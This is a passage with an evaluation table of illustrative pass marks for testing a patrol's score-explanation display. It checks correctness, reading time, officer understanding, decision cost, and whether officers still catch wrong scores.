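The pass marks below are invented for the patrol and assume the test with 12 officers. Another team should base its own on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A display that meets every condition except the stricter one for safeguards, in the last column, can still be used at sea as a convenience, but the patrol then needs some other protection against wrong scores.

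| What to check | How to measure it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions are correct | Recalculate 1,000 logged explanations with separate software | Every set adds up to the difference in scores, apart from rounding |
| Readers see the same numbers | Compare the commander's and governor's views of the same ships | No difference in any factor that both can see |
| Counterfactuals are correct | Change the named fact and run the model again | The new score matches the display every time |
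| The explanation fits the time budget | Time officers reading it during a simulated busy watch | 90% of readings take 8 seconds or less |
| Officers understand it | Ask what the score would be if the main reason were an error | 90% of answers are correct |
| Decisions improve | Add up the cost of all wrong decisions with each display | Lower cost than with the score alone, with a 95% interval that excludes zero |
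| Decisions are fast enough | Count decisions made after the deadline | No more than with the score alone |
| Officers still use good advice | Compare hit rates | The 95% interval rules out a fall of more than 5 points |
| Officers catch scores that are too high | Compare correct rejection rates for these scores only | The interval rules out a fall of more than 15 points; for a safeguard, it shows a rise |
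| Officers catch scores that are too low | Compare correct rejection rates for these scores only | The interval rules out a fall of more than 15 points; for a safeguard, it shows a rise |
| Warnings stay rare | Count ships on the chart with a missing-data flag | Fewer than 10% on an ordinary day |
| The log is complete | Recreate 50 old explanations from the stored inputs and model version | All 50 match |
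| The benefit lasts | Repeat the test with new ships after six months of use | Every item above still passes |
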